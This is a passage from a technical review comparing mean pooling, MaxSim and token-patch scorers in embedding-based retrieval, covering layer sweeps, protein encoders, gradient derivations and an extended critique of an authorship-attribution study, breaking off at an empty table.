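Here $s_{\text{single}}$ is the cosine of the two end-of-text vectors, and $s_{\text{late}}$ is MaxSim divided by the number of query tokens. On 24 visual-document tasks, the sum scores 80.10, against 79.27 for the pooled score alone.

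The researchers ran two layer sweeps with this sum. In the first, the pooled score always came from the last layer, and only the layer supplying the tokens changed. In the second, the pooled score and the tokens came from the same layer. The last column below is the first sweep's result minus 79.27, which shows how much the tokens added.

| Layer (of 28) | Pooled score fixed at last layer | Both from this layer | Added by tokens in the first sweep |
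|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79.42 | 48.59 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 79.83 | 62.28 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 79.67 | 64.77 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 79.70 | 60.71 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 80.16 | 72.34 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 80.04 | 76.29 | 0.77 |
| 28 | 80.10 | 80.10 | 0.83 |

The average moves by less than 0.8 points in the first sweep, while the second sweep climbs from 48.59 to 80.10. The token vectors at layer 4 are identical in both sweeps, so the 31-point difference comes entirely from the pooled vector. Taken alone, the first sweep might suggest that depth hardly matters, and the second that the lower layers are of little use.

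Both curves reflect more than the tokens. The flat curve varies little mostly because it includes a fixed pooled score, which would reach 79.27 without the tokens. Once we subtract that score, the layer 4 tokens add less than a fifth of what the last layer's tokens add. The steep curve may exaggerate how much the tokens differ between layers, because it also depends on each layer's end-of-text vector, which training prepared for comparison only at the last layer. The dip at layer 16 could come from weak tokens or a weak end-of-text vector.

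The scale of the MaxSim scores may flatten the first curve further. At a layer where $\kappa = 3$ in the formula above, differences in MaxSim are a tenth as large, so they can rarely change the order of candidates when the pooled score keeps its full range. The tokens would then seem to add little even if they ranked the candidates well. The researchers varied the weight of the MaxSim term only at the last layer, where half, equal and double weight gave 79.82, 80.10 and 80.20. A sweep with MaxSim alone would avoid these problems, but the researchers report only its end point, 68.70 at layer 28.

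With the pooled score fixed, only jina-embeddings-v4 has a clear peak. On ten of the visual-document tasks, its last layer scores more than 2.5 points above every other layer tested. The Qwen models' scores barely change across layers. In the 8-billion-parameter version, layer 28 of 36 scores best, but only 0.24 points above the last layer.

Jina's peak may reflect its training, since its developers also trained it for token matching. Adding SMART to its single-vector mode raised its score on the 24 tasks from 76.29 to 81.44, slightly above the 80.91 of its multi-vector mode. But this doesn't show that frozen matching can replace token-level training, because Jina had already had some token-level training.

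### A test of local detail

The researchers also built a test that should be hard for the pooled vector. They made pairs of synthetic reports, each a five-by-five grid of charts in which a short code labels a marker, such as a red star. The wrong report contains the same codes and markers in different pairings, so checking that both are present can't distinguish the two reports. Each of 1,000 queries asks for one pairing. Accuracy was 31.9% with the pooled score, 56.8% with MaxSim and 42.6% with their sum, where guessing would give 50%.

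The 1,000 queries are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 40 pairs of reports. If one report in a pair tends to score higher whatever the query, the test is closer to 40 independent trials, with a standard error of about 8 points, and MaxSim's lead over chance is within the noise. The pooled score's result would also be less strange, since a scorer that can't detect the pairings should be right about half the time. Jina's multi-vector mode and ColPali, another model trained for token matching, scored 50.9% and 48.7%.

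MaxSim's advantage also depends on how similar the reports are. When the wrong report shared only 4% of the codes and markers, the pooled score did slightly better than MaxSim (70.0% against 68.5%). Real documents are rarely near-duplicates, and SMART's gains on ordinary tasks are much smaller. The gains are largest where details matter, and image classification got worse by 0.28 points.

### What averaging hides in protein encoders

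The evidence that token matching can find what pooling misses is stronger for proteins. A protein language model treats each amino acid in a chain as a token. In *ProtSent*, Ofer, Perets and colleagues (2026) used two such encoders, both ESM-2 models, to search 2,207 protein domains for members of the same family, before and after contrastive training through mean pooling. Each row below compares scorers on the same weights. The measure is mean average precision, which is 1 when every relative ranks above every non-relative.

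| Encoder | Cosine of means | MaxSim | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 35 million parameters | 0.421 | 0.545 | 0.124 |
| ESM-2, 150 million parameters | 0.424 | 0.606 | 0.182 |
| ProtSent, 35 million parameters | 0.646 | 0.684 | 0.038 |
| ProtSent, 150 million parameters | 0.705 | 0.750 | 0.045 |

The averages are over 1,693 queries, and the 95% confidence intervals for all four gains exclude zero. The results show that comparing averaged vectors loses information that the token vectors hold. They can't show that MaxSim finds this information at a different depth, because this experiment isn't a layer sweep. The study's only layer sweep uses probes on averaged vectors.

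Some of the loss may come from cosine similarity rather than averaging. To test recognition of distantly related proteins, Ofer and colleagues classified each protein by its nearest neighbours, using averaged vectors from the smaller ESM-2 model. Accuracy rose from 58.4% to 68.0% after whitening, a linear transformation that evens out how much the vectors vary in different directions. Whitening can't add information, so the averaged vectors must have held useful information that the original distances didn't fully reflect.

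MaxSim's gains shrink after training with mean pooling, which fits Hara and colleagues' finding that such training usually makes averaging less harmful. The training also improved MaxSim's own results, by 0.139 and 0.144, much as pooled training made the Qwen model's tokens easier to match. The larger gain in the larger untuned model may not be a general trend, because MaxSim on untuned ESM-2 gets worse as the model grows when the task is to find members of the same superfamily, a broader group.

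MaxSim alone beats the pooled score in these encoders but loses to it in the Qwen model. For the trained protein encoders, this may be because mean pooling includes every token at the last layer, so training adjusts each one directly. Qwen's training directly adjusts only the end-of-text token at that layer. The tasks also differ, since a protein search compares two inputs of the same kind, while a document search often compares a short question with an image of a page.

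### Combining vectors from several layers

A search system could also use several layers at once. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2025), in *Investigating Multi-layer Representations for Dense Passage Retrieval*, represented each document by one vector from each of several layers. The vector is CLS in BERT and the mean of the tokens in T5. The score is the largest dot product between the query's last-layer vector and any of the document's vectors:

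$$s(q,d) = \max_{\ell\in S}\;\mathbf{h}_q\cdot\mathbf{h}_d^{(\ell)}$$

The maximum runs over the layers in the set $S$, not over tokens as in MaxSim. Xie and Lukasiewicz fine-tuned new encoders for each set of layers, so the models aren't frozen.

The last few layers helped most reliably. On questions from the SQuAD dataset, BERT's last layer alone put a correct passage among the top five results 38.8% of the time. Adding layers 9 to 11 raised this to 41.6%, adding layers 1 to 3 left it almost unchanged at 38.5%, and adding layers 3, 6 and 9 lowered it to 34.6%. In T5, the evenly spaced layers did slightly better than the last four (32.9% versus 32.0%). Accuracy tended to fall as the number of vectors per document rose from two to eight.

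In the models with two and four vectors, Xie and Lukasiewicz found that the last layer supplied the maximum for every query in the SQuAD development set, so the extra vectors had no effect during search. The gain therefore probably came from training, rather than from information that layers 9 to 11 hold and layer 12 lacks. They suggest that taking the maximum over layers during training acts as a regulariser, a constraint that reduces overfitting.

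The pooling results support the same conclusion. On another dataset, Natural Questions, averaging the vectors of all 12 BERT layers gave 67.2% top-five accuracy, below the 68.1% of the last layer alone, and averaging layers 10 and 12 gave 68.0%. The best method used several layers in the training loss but only the last layer's CLS vector during search. It reached 68.7% with either set of layers, and on SQuAD the version with layers 10 and 12 reached 42.5%. Pairing layer 12 with layer 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 in this method gave between 67.4% and 68.7% on Natural Questions, with no steady trend. Each figure comes from a single training run, so it's hard to say that any of these layers is better than another.

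### Depth in a frozen model

Testing each layer of a frozen model can show which layer's vectors work best with a given scorer on a given task. Running mean pooling alone and MaxSim alone on the same model could also show whether the best layer depends on the scorer, but none of these studies reports results for both at every layer.

Even two such curves wouldn't show which layers the model depends on. Scoring the tokens at layer 8 ignores every layer above it, and a drop at layer 9 might only mean that cosine similarity suits those vectors less well. In SMART, adding a trained linear map on top of the frozen last-layer tokens raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 80.10 to 81.25, so plain cosine was missing some of the information in those tokens.

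A frozen model also cannot show what training with MaxSim would do. That training changes the weights in every layer, so the best layer for matching could move up, move down or stay where it was. In the SMART study, researchers trained Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct on the same documents in two ways, once through the end-of-text vector and once through MaxSim. The first model scored 72.60, or 74.18 with token matching added afterwards, and the second scored 78.31. Changing only the scorer therefore gave 28% of the improvement from training with MaxSim. The share is even smaller when the mean-trained authorship encoder is scored with MaxSim.

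The study has no layer sweep for these two models, so we don't know whether training with MaxSim moved the best layer. Kulumba and colleagues' claim about layers 10 and 16 is about encoders they trained separately with each scorer, so a layer profile of a frozen model could not confirm or refute it.

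## What the training gradients predict about depth

The gradients of the training loss might show how training with a given scorer changes a model's layers, which testing a frozen model can't. They specify how each token vector would have to move to lower the loss, and training adjusts the weights of every layer accordingly. Kulumba and colleagues argue from these gradients that mean pooling forces an encoder to gather the authorship signal early, while MaxSim allows the encoder to do so as late as the upper layers. Their formula for MaxSim appears to describe the wrong passage, and even the corrected gradients don't imply that either encoder will finish gathering the signal at a particular depth.

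### From gradients to layers

The argument has four steps:

1. Under mean pooling, every token receives the same gradient, so training can't single out the tokens that reveal most about the author.
2. The scorer sees only the average. The encoder must therefore arrange the token vectors so that their average points in a direction that encodes authorship.
3. This takes coordination across the whole passage, which has to happen at some intermediate layer.
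4. Under MaxSim, only the tokens that the maximum selects receive a gradient, and the scorer reads them one at a time. The encoder can keep refining them through the upper layers, where features are more abstract and depend more on context.

If this is right, copying in the positive's token vectors should start to restore the correct ranking at an earlier layer under mean pooling than under MaxSim. Token patches should fall in between, with larger patches closer to mean pooling. The theory predicts only this order, not the specific layers or the size of the gap. Kulumba and colleagues later measured depths that fit the order (layer 10 for mean pooling, 15 for two-token patches and 16 for MaxSim), but this match doesn't show that the gradients explain the order.

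### The loss term

An anchor's token vectors affect its loss through its scores against the candidate passages. The chain rule therefore splits the gradient for anchor token $i$ into a loss term and a scorer term for each candidate $x$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_i^a} = \sum_{x}\underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s(a,x)}}_{\text{loss term}}\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial s(a,x)}{\partial \mathbf{h}_i^a}}_{\text{scorer term}}$$

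The sum covers the positive and all the negatives, although Kulumba and colleagues write the product for a single score. The loss term is $-(1-\pi_p)/\tau$ for the positive and $\pi_n/\tau$ for each negative, where $\pi_x$ is candidate $x$'s share of the total weight in InfoNCE. These terms always sum to zero. For example, if the positive has 60% of the weight and one hard negative has 30%, the terms are $-0.4/\tau$ for the positive, $0.3/\tau$ for the hard negative and $0.1/\tau$ for all the other negatives together.

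The term that Kulumba and colleagues call identical across scorers has the same formula for each one, but its values depend on the scores. The size of the scores and the temperature can therefore make it behave very differently under mean pooling and MaxSim.

### The scorer term

All three scorers use cosine similarity, so they share one building block. The gradient of $\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})$ with respect to $\mathbf{u}$ is

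$$G(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\hat{\mathbf{v}}-\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert}$$

where a hat marks a vector scaled to length 1. It points in the direction that turns $\mathbf{u}$ towards $\mathbf{v}$, and it is zero if they already point the same way.

For mean pooling, each of the $m$ anchor tokens contributes $1/m$ of the average, so each receives

$$\frac{\partial s_{\text{mean}}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_i^a} = \frac{1}{m}\,G(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^a,\bar{\mathbf{h}}^p)$$

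This doesn't depend on $i$. A comma and a rare noun get the same push, in direction as well as size.

For MaxSim, let $j^*(i)$ be the candidate token that best matches anchor token $i$. The gradients on the two sides are

$$\frac{\partial s_{\text{MaxSim}}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_i^a} = G\big(\mathbf{h}_i^a,\mathbf{h}_{j^*(i)}^p\big), \qquad \frac{\partial s_{\text{MaxSim}}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_j^p} = \sum_{i:\,j^*(i)=j} G\big(\mathbf{h}_j^p,\mathbf{h}_i^a\big)$$

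Every anchor token has a best match, so it receives a gradient unless it already points in exactly the same direction as that match. A candidate token receives a gradient only if an anchor token selects it, and if several do, their contributions add up. Pony, Ezer and colleagues (2026) derived the same asymmetry in *FLASH-MAXSIM* while writing a faster GPU program for MaxSim. The document side was harder to program because many query tokens can select the same document token.

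Token patches combine the two patterns. Every anchor token in patch $i$ receives the same gradient, $\frac{1}{n}G(\mathbf{p}_i^a,\mathbf{p}_{j^*(i)}^p)$, and on the candidate side only the selected patches receive any gradient.

### Which side is sparse

Kulumba and colleagues define and train with the score from the anchor to the positive, $s(a,p)$, but their gradient formula for an anchor token would be correct for the reverse score, $s(p,a)$. The formula runs over the positive's tokens and gives the anchor token a gradient only when it is the best match for one of them.

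An example with two tokens per passage shows the difference. Let the anchor tokens be $\mathbf{a}_1=(1,0)$ and $\mathbf{a}_2=(0,1)$, and the positive tokens be $\mathbf{p}_1=(0.8,0.6)$ and $\mathbf{p}_2=(0,-1)$. Both anchor tokens match $\mathbf{p}_1$ best, so the score is $0.8+0.6=1.4$.

| Token | Gradient of $s(a,p)$ | Published formula for anchor tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{a}_1$ | (0, 0.6) | (0, −0.4) |
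| $\mathbf{a}_2$ | (0.8, 0) | (0, 0) |
| $\mathbf{p}_1$ | (−0.12, 0.16) | – |
| $\mathbf{p}_2$ | (0, 0) | – |

The published formula gives $\mathbf{a}_2$ no gradient, because both positive tokens match $\mathbf{a}_1$ best. But moving $\mathbf{a}_2$ to (0.1, 1) raises the score from 1.40 to about 1.48, and the true gradient of $\mathbf{a}_2$ is the largest of the four.

This may be only a slip in the indices, but the argument depends on it. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that most tokens aren't updated, which can't be true of anchor tokens and isn't necessarily true of candidate tokens. If 130 anchor tokens each selected one of 130 candidate tokens at random, about 37% of the candidate tokens would go unselected. Each candidate is also a negative for other anchors in the batch, whose tokens make their own selections, though a negative with little weight contributes little. Most tokens would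 receive no gradient only if the selections were heavily concentrated on a few tokens.

The maximum also doesn't give informative tokens a larger loss term. *Rethinking the Role of Token Retrieval in Multi-Vector Retrieval* (2023) derives the gradient for each winning similarity and finds that it depends on the score of the whole document, so a match between two copies of "the" gets the same loss term as a match between two unusual phrases. The paper proposes a different scorer, which counts a match only if it also beats tokens from other documents in the batch. Unlike MaxSim, that scorer leaves some query tokens without a gradient, so it would be a better test of the sparsity argument.

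MaxSim can still be selective in another way, by favouring discriminative tokens. If an anchor token finds an identical best match in every candidate, its scorer term is the same for all of them, and the contributions cancel because the loss terms sum to zero. A token whose matches differ between the positive and the negatives keeps a net gradient. This selectivity comes from the comparison between candidates, not from the maximum alone.

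The contrast is therefore better described as shared versus individual gradients. Mean pooling pushes every token of a passage in the same direction, while MaxSim pushes each anchor token towards or away from its own matches. The MaxSim model masks punctuation, so punctuation tokens get no direct gradient on either side. Mean pooling, as Kulumba and colleagues describe it, counts punctuation like any other token, so the two models also differ in which tokens they score.

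### Below the last layer

These formulas apply to the vectors that the scorer reads. In lower layers, a token also affects the score through every other token that later attends to it. If $\mathbf{g}_i$ is the gradient for token $i$ at the last layer $L$, the gradient for token $k$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\mathbf{h}_k^{(\ell)}} = \sum_i\left(\frac{\partial\mathbf{h}_i^{(L)}}{\partial\mathbf{h}_k^{(\ell)}}\right)^{\top}\mathbf{g}_i$$

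*Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* uses the same chain rule to explain how training on a single pooled vector can shape the other tokens. Here, the chain rule implies that gradients that are equal at the top layer don't stay equal in lower layers.

A simplified attention layer adds to each token a weighted average of all the tokens, with fixed weights $\alpha_{ik}$ for how much token $i$ attends to token $k$. Under mean pooling, every token has the same gradient $\mathbf{g}$ at the layer's output. At its input, token $k$ has the gradient $(1+\sum_i\alpha_{ik})\,\mathbf{g}$. If there are three tokens and each puts a weight of 0.8 on token 1 and 0.1 on each of tokens 2 and 3, token 1 receives $3.4\,\mathbf{g}$ and the other two receive $1.3\,\mathbf{g}$ each. In a real layer, the attention weights depend on the tokens, and the rest of the layer transforms each token differently,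 so the gradients also differ in direction.

Training through mean pooling can therefore favour some tokens over others at every layer except the last. MaxSim's gradient also tends to become denser below the last layer, because an unselected candidate token receives a gradient once a selected one has attended to it. In passages of about 130 tokens, this can happen within one or two layers. The two gradients differ most clearly in density at the top of the encoder, but in the theory this difference explains what happens around layer 10.

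The averaging model that Kulumba and colleagues patched pools a learned mixture of layers. If layer $\ell$ has weight $\beta_\ell$ in the mixture, its tokens receive a direct gradient proportional to $\beta_\ell/m$ in addition to the gradient from later layers. This gives the middle layers a direct route to the score, which the MaxSim model lacks, and could encourage an early signal even if the uniform gradient had no such effect. Kulumba and colleagues treat the mixture as a reweighting that leaves the analysis intact and note that it adds little accuracy, but it could still change the depth at which the signal forms.

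### The missing premise

With ordinary mean pooling, the scorer reads the average over tokens at the last layer, so that average must encode authorship. The gradients don't require the average at any earlier layer to encode it. An encoder could keep the signal in a form that averaging would cancel, then use its last layer to write the signal into every token in the same direction. The final average would distinguish authors, every token would receive the same gradient at the top, and the signal would consolidate at the last layer.

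An encoder trained with MaxSim could just as well gather the signal by layer 5 and let the residual stream carry it to the top. Step 4 explains why such an encoder can wait until later layers, but the only reason it gives for waiting is the suggestion that the features there are richer. Mean pooling could also use those features if the last layers put them into the average.

The claim that averaging needs coordination across the passage is also too strong. Averaged embeddings already reflect how often a word such as "the" occurs, without any attention. Many of the habits that distinguish authors are frequencies of this kind, which mean pooling aggregates by itself.

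The predicted order follows only if there is a reason for training to push the signal down the encoder under mean pooling. Lower layers may learn additive features more easily, or a signal may take several layers to spread evenly over the tokens once it has formed. The uniform gradient isn't a sufficient reason, because it is present from the first training step, while in Kulumba and colleagues' own checkpoints the mean-pooling signal starts near the top and moves down later.

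Freezing the lower layers would test whether early consolidation is necessary. Researchers could fix the first ten layers at their pretrained values and train only the rest, once with each scorer. If mean pooling depends on the lower layers to consolidate the signal, it should lose much more accuracy than MaxSim. If it loses about the same, then training happens to produce early consolidation, and a bottleneck in the scorer doesn't explain it.

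### What averaging can lose

Kulumba and colleagues also argue that the average holds less information. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. By the data processing inequality, computing something from $X$ can't add information about $Y$, so if $Y$ is the author and $\mathbf{H}$ is the full set of token vectors,

$$I(Y;\bar{\mathbf{h}}) \le I(Y;\mathbf{H})$$

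The two sides are equal only when the average keeps all the information about the author in the token vectors. The inequality is correct, but it doesn't rank the two scorers, because it compares the average with the full set of token vectors. The MaxSim score is computed from those vectors too, and can also lose information.

Mean pooling and MaxSim can each detect differences that the other misses. As we saw earlier, MaxSim can tell apart some passages that have the same mean direction. For the reverse case, suppose "the" has the vector (1, 0) and "cat" has the vector (0, 1). One passage contains "the" three times and "cat" once, and the other contains "the" once and "cat" three times. Every token has a perfect match in the other passage, so MaxSim gives the maximum score of 4. The means are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), with a cosine of only 0.6. Mean pooling therefore detects the difference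 in word frequency, which MaxSim misses unless the encoder represents it in the token vectors.

This suggests another possible explanation for the order of the layers. An encoder trained with MaxSim must use attention to write frequencies into individual token vectors before it can use them, and that may take more layers than averaging does. The published explanation attributes the order to a bottleneck in mean pooling rather than to this weakness of MaxSim.

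The inequality also applies to a fixed set of token vectors, but training changes them. An encoder can learn to encode the authorship signal so that averaging preserves it, and Hara and colleagues found that most encoders trained with mean pooling lost less by averaging than the models they started from. Limited capacity is not an obvious obstacle either, since twenty bits are enough to label a million authors and the average has 768 numbers.

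The inequality holds at every layer. Each layer computes its token vectors from those of the layer below, so the information about the author in the full set of vectors can only stay the same or fall with depth. The information in their average can rise, however, because attention can convert a signal into a form that survives averaging. A consolidation layer would be one where this happens, but the inequality doesn't determine which layer that is.

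Alignment scores, which are lower when passages by the same author lie closer together, are poor evidence on their own that averaging destroyed the signal. Kulumba and colleagues see the loss of information in how the trained models arrange passages, and report an alignment of 0.091 for MaxSim and 0.154 for mean pooling. But two-token patches score 0.201, worse than mean pooling, even though that model retrieves slightly better than MaxSim. The pretrained encoder has the best score, 0.069, probably because its vectors all lie close together whoever wrote the text.

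### Word order

As an example of lost information, Kulumba and colleagues describe two passages that use the same function words equally often but in different orders. They claim that MaxSim can distinguish the passages and mean pooling can't. But as we saw earlier, shuffling the final token vectors changes neither score. For MaxSim, reordering the anchor's vectors only reorders the terms of the sum, and reordering the candidate's vectors leaves each maximum the same.

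*LEMUR* (2026) and *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (Jayaram, 2026) explicitly define MaxSim on unordered sets of vectors.

Shuffling the words before encoding is different because it can change the vectors themselves. Attention and position information make the vector for "dog" depend on where the word stands, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" can differ in both their mean and their MaxSim score. If each word always had the same vector, the two sentences would be identical under both scorers. MaxSim may be better at detecting changes in the vectors, since averaging can cancel them.

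Among the three scorers, only token patches use order directly, because the order determines which tokens share a patch. If tokens A, B, C and D have perpendicular vectors and each patch holds two tokens, ABCD scores 2 against itself and 1 against ACBD, while mean pooling and MaxSim treat the two sequences as identical. Patches capture only very local order, since swapping the tokens within a patch or reordering whole patches doesn't change the score.

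### How much a single vector can hold

A separate line of work asks how many different search results a single vector can support. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a lower bound on the number of dimensions $d$. They assume that queries and documents are vectors of length 1 and that the score is their dot product. Every possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$ must be the right answer to some query, and each right document must outscore each wrong one by at least $2\gamma$. Then

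$$d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof is a packing argument. Queries with different answers must lie at least $2\gamma$ apart, and a given number of dimensions can fit only a limited number of points that far apart. With $\gamma=0.1$ and a million documents, the bound is 52 dimensions for answers of 10 documents, 425 for 100 and 3,296 for 1,000. Without the required gap, about $2k$ dimensions are enough for any number of documents, although the vectors may need unlimited precision.

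The bound applies to any single vector, whether averaged or taken from a CLS token, but not to MaxSim. Jayaram showed that single vectors sometimes need vastly more numbers than sets of vectors to approximate MaxSim scores. But a search engine only has to rank documents correctly, and Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, showed that single vectors of moderate size can correctly rank the documents in Jayaram's hard case. They then constructed a family of tasks in which ranking itself takes exponentially many dimensions with single vectors but not with MaxSim. The smallest task in that family gives each document about 772 million vectors, so we can't infer much from the proof about 130-token passages.

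In authorship attribution, each passage belongs to exactly one author or group of co-authors, so the right answers form separate groups and the embedding needs to represent only a small fraction of the possible sets of answers. Two dimensions are enough to rank the right answers first if their cosines can be arbitrarily close to those of wrong answers. If each author has a different point on a circle and all of that author's passages are placed there, a query at that point has a cosine of 1 with those passages and less with all others. Requiring a minimum difference in cosine raises the number of dimensions needed, but the number of authors that fit grows exponentially with the dimension, so 768 should be plenty. Limited capacity in Weller and colleagues' sense is therefore an unlikely cause of the four-fold performance gap.

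It is harder to tell whether an encoder can learn such an arrangement from text. Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a test of simple queries about who likes a given thing, each with two right answers. In the version with 46 documents, the best single-vector model found 54.3% of the right answers in its top two results, while a model that uses MaxSim found 83.5%. The single-vector model had 4,096 dimensions, though 12 are enough when an optimiser sets the vectors directly.

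Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, found the same kind of gap on ordinary search tasks. They kept the document vectors fixed and searched for the best vector for each query. On nearly all 20 datasets, these vectors could retrieve at least 95% of the right documents, but trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50% on new queries. On the full LIMIT test, with 50,000 documents, a fine-tuned single-vector model answered its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right documents for new ones, while a fine-tuned MaxSim model found 99.8%. The two models have different base encoders, and matching words helps more on LIMIT than on the authorship data, which was designed to make it less useful. Still, the results suggest that the scorer can strongly affect what an encoder learns to generalise, even when a single vector can represent the answer.

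## Training one encoder with different scorers

Kulumba and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the scorer changes what an encoder learns. They trained ModernBERT separately with each scorer and found that most of the four-fold gap between MaxSim and mean pooling arises in training rather than in the readout. But every model used the same temperature, which suits MaxSim and probably hurts mean pooling, so we can't yet attribute the result to averaging.

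### Separating authors from topics

The passages come from HAL, a French open-access repository of research papers. Kulumba and colleagues built the HALvest corpus from 778,000 of its papers, which are in 56 languages and total about 17 billion tokens. For HALvest-Contrastive, they cut the English papers into passages of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 sentences and arranged the passages in triplets. The four-sentence version has 1.4 million triplets for training and 14,300 for testing.

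The label for each passage is its full set of co-authors, which is a single person in about 51% of triplets. A passage by Smith and Jones therefore counts as a wrong answer for an anchor by Smith and Lee. Among the wrong passages that one model ranked second to fifth, 11.4% shared at least one author with the anchor, compared with none in 500 random pairs.

Kulumba and colleagues used BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, to test whether different-paper positives and same-field negatives keep topic from giving the author away. On four-sentence passages, BM25 ranked the positive above the negative 79.3% of the time when the anchor and positive could come from the same paper, and 68.4% of the time when they had to come from different papers. The second figure is still above the 50% expected from guessing, though they call the drop a collapse, and on eight-sentence passages BM25 reaches 78.2%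 even with different papers. Shared vocabulary remains a useful clue, probably because the fields are so broad. One field covers all of the humanities and social sciences, and two papers by the same historian will usually share more words than a historian's paper and an economist's.

The stricter rule also made little difference to training. A RoBERTa model trained without it scored 87.0% on the strict four-sentence test, and one trained with it scored 88.1%.

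Most of the 256 negatives for each anchor are other passages in the batch, which can come from any field. Recognising the anchor's field helps the encoder rule out those from other fields. That probably explains why 61% of the high-ranking wrong passages came from the anchor's own field, whereas 20% of random pairs share a field. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to the field-matched negatives, but those should have the opposite effect, because the field can't distinguish a positive from a negative that shares it.

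The benchmark therefore measures both author recognition and recognition of the authors' narrow specialities. MaxSim is good at matching rare technical terms, so some of its advantage may come from recognising specialities.

### Results for each scorer

Each model starts from ModernBERT-base and trains for one epoch with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. At test time it uses the scorer it trained with. The model card for the released mean-pooling model, *deep-stylometry-modernbert-mean*, also lists a two-layer projection head, a small network on top of ModernBERT that the paper doesn't mention. "The encoder" below includes this head.

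Recall@20 is the share of anchors whose correct match appears in the top 20 results, and nDCG@20 is higher when the match is nearer the top. The last column shows results on PAN19, a collection of fan fiction, without further training. In this test, the model has to score a passage by the same author above one by a different author, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Scorer | Recall@20, four sentences | nDCG@20, four sentences | PAN19 accuracy |
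|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.121 | 0.063 | 0.520 |
| MaxSim | 0.485 | 0.364 | 0.719 |
| Two-token patches | 0.497 | 0.365 | 0.740 |
| Three-token patches | 0.495 | 0.361 | 0.724 |
| Four-token patches | 0.472 | 0.339 | 0.740 |
| Five-token patches | 0.478 | 0.341 | 0.704 |
| One patch per word | 0.482 | 0.358 | 0.715 |

MaxSim's advantage persists in the PAN19 fiction, which suggests that it doesn't come only from academic jargon. The mean-pooling model generalises badly to PAN19, with an accuracy barely above chance.

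Patch size matters surprisingly little in this table. Five-token patches reduce a typical four-sentence passage from 133 vectors to 27, yet recall falls by only 0.7 points. On ten-sentence passages, they beat MaxSim by 0.754 to 0.740. Nearly all of the loss occurs somewhere between 27 vectors and one, where recall is 0.121, so averaging does not appear to destroy the authorship signal steadily.

Kulumba and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing the patch size, $n \approx 0.18\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the number of tokens in the passage. They present it as a description of six data points, but the data may not support even that. Two-token and three-token patches never differ by more than 0.7 points of Recall@20 at any passage length. Four-token patches do worse than five-token patches at all five lengths, which is inconsistent with a smooth optimum around two or three. The most likely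 explanation is variation between training runs, which would then be about as large as the differences the rule is based on.

### Is the gap in the readout or the encoder?

Scoring the mean-trained encoder with MaxSim closes only about 7% of the gap on four-sentence passages, and results are similar at the other lengths.

| Sentences | Mean-trained, mean scorer | Mean-trained, MaxSim scorer | MaxSim-trained, MaxSim scorer | Share of gap closed |
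|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.280 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.121 | 0.147 | 0.485 | 7% |
| 6 | 0.163 | 0.193 | 0.603 | 7% |
| 8 | 0.211 | 0.247 | 0.690 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.246 | 0.287 | 0.740 | 8% |

Kulumba and colleagues describe the swap as an improvement of about 20%. That figure is correct relative to the low starting point, but the swap did not close 20% of the gap.

The models in the third and fourth columns both use MaxSim and the same architecture, and differ only in their weights. One finds the right match more than twice as often as the other on ten-sentence passages and more than three times as often on four-sentence ones, so the two encoders must have learned different things. Some of the difference could be in the projection head rather than in ModernBERT's own layers, and this swap doesn't show how much is in each.

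The reverse swap, scoring a MaxSim-trained encoder with mean pooling, has not yet been tested. If recall stayed high, a single averaged vector would be enough, and the problem would lie in how the mean-pooling model was trained. If recall fell to around 0.12, the encoder's advantage would depend on a scorer that compares individual tokens. Kulumba has released both models, so anyone can run this test.

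Kulumba and colleagues repeated the swap on E5, a general-purpose multilingual encoder that had no authorship training and normally uses mean pooling. On four-sentence passages, MaxSim raised its Recall@20 from 0.167 to 0.203, again about a fifth. On PAN19, recall nearly doubled, from 0.097 to 0.179. Averaging frozen token vectors therefore loses some information, and the amount depends on the texts.

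E5's starting score is more informative than its improvement. With a single averaged vector and no authorship training, E5 scored 0.167, while the model trained on 1.4 million authorship triplets with mean pooling scored only 0.121. E5's nDCG@20 was also about twice as high (0.124 against 0.063), and its accuracy on PAN19 was higher (0.628 against 0.520). The authorship-trained model did better on Recall@100 (0.294 against 0.269). E5 has a different base model and had much more training in comparing texts. Still, an averaged vector can clearly score above 0.121 on this task, and the mean-pooled baseline may have had a problem in training, since it scored lower than a model with no authorship training.

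### The learned-patch anomaly

The paper may already contain something close to the missing reverse swap. Kulumba and colleagues trained another model that sets its own patch boundaries. A small network maps each token's vector to a probability $q_t$ that a new patch starts there. In training, the model samples cuts from these probabilities. At test time, it cuts only where $q_t$ exceeds 0.5, and the first token always starts a patch.

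The boundaries need an extra loss term to keep them sensible. The first version rewarded the model for cutting more often, and it ended up with one token per patch. The second version was

$$\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}q_t-\frac{1}{3}\right)^2$$

which is smallest when the average probability is one third, for patches of about three tokens. The model satisfied it by giving every token a probability of about one third. Since none of these exceeds 0.5, the model makes no cuts at test time and the whole passage becomes one patch, which amounts to mean pooling.

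The paper draws that conclusion, and one of its table captions states that the model's results track those of mean pooling. The results in the tables are nowhere near mean pooling:

| Sentences | Mean pooling | Learned patches | MaxSim |
|---|---|---|---|
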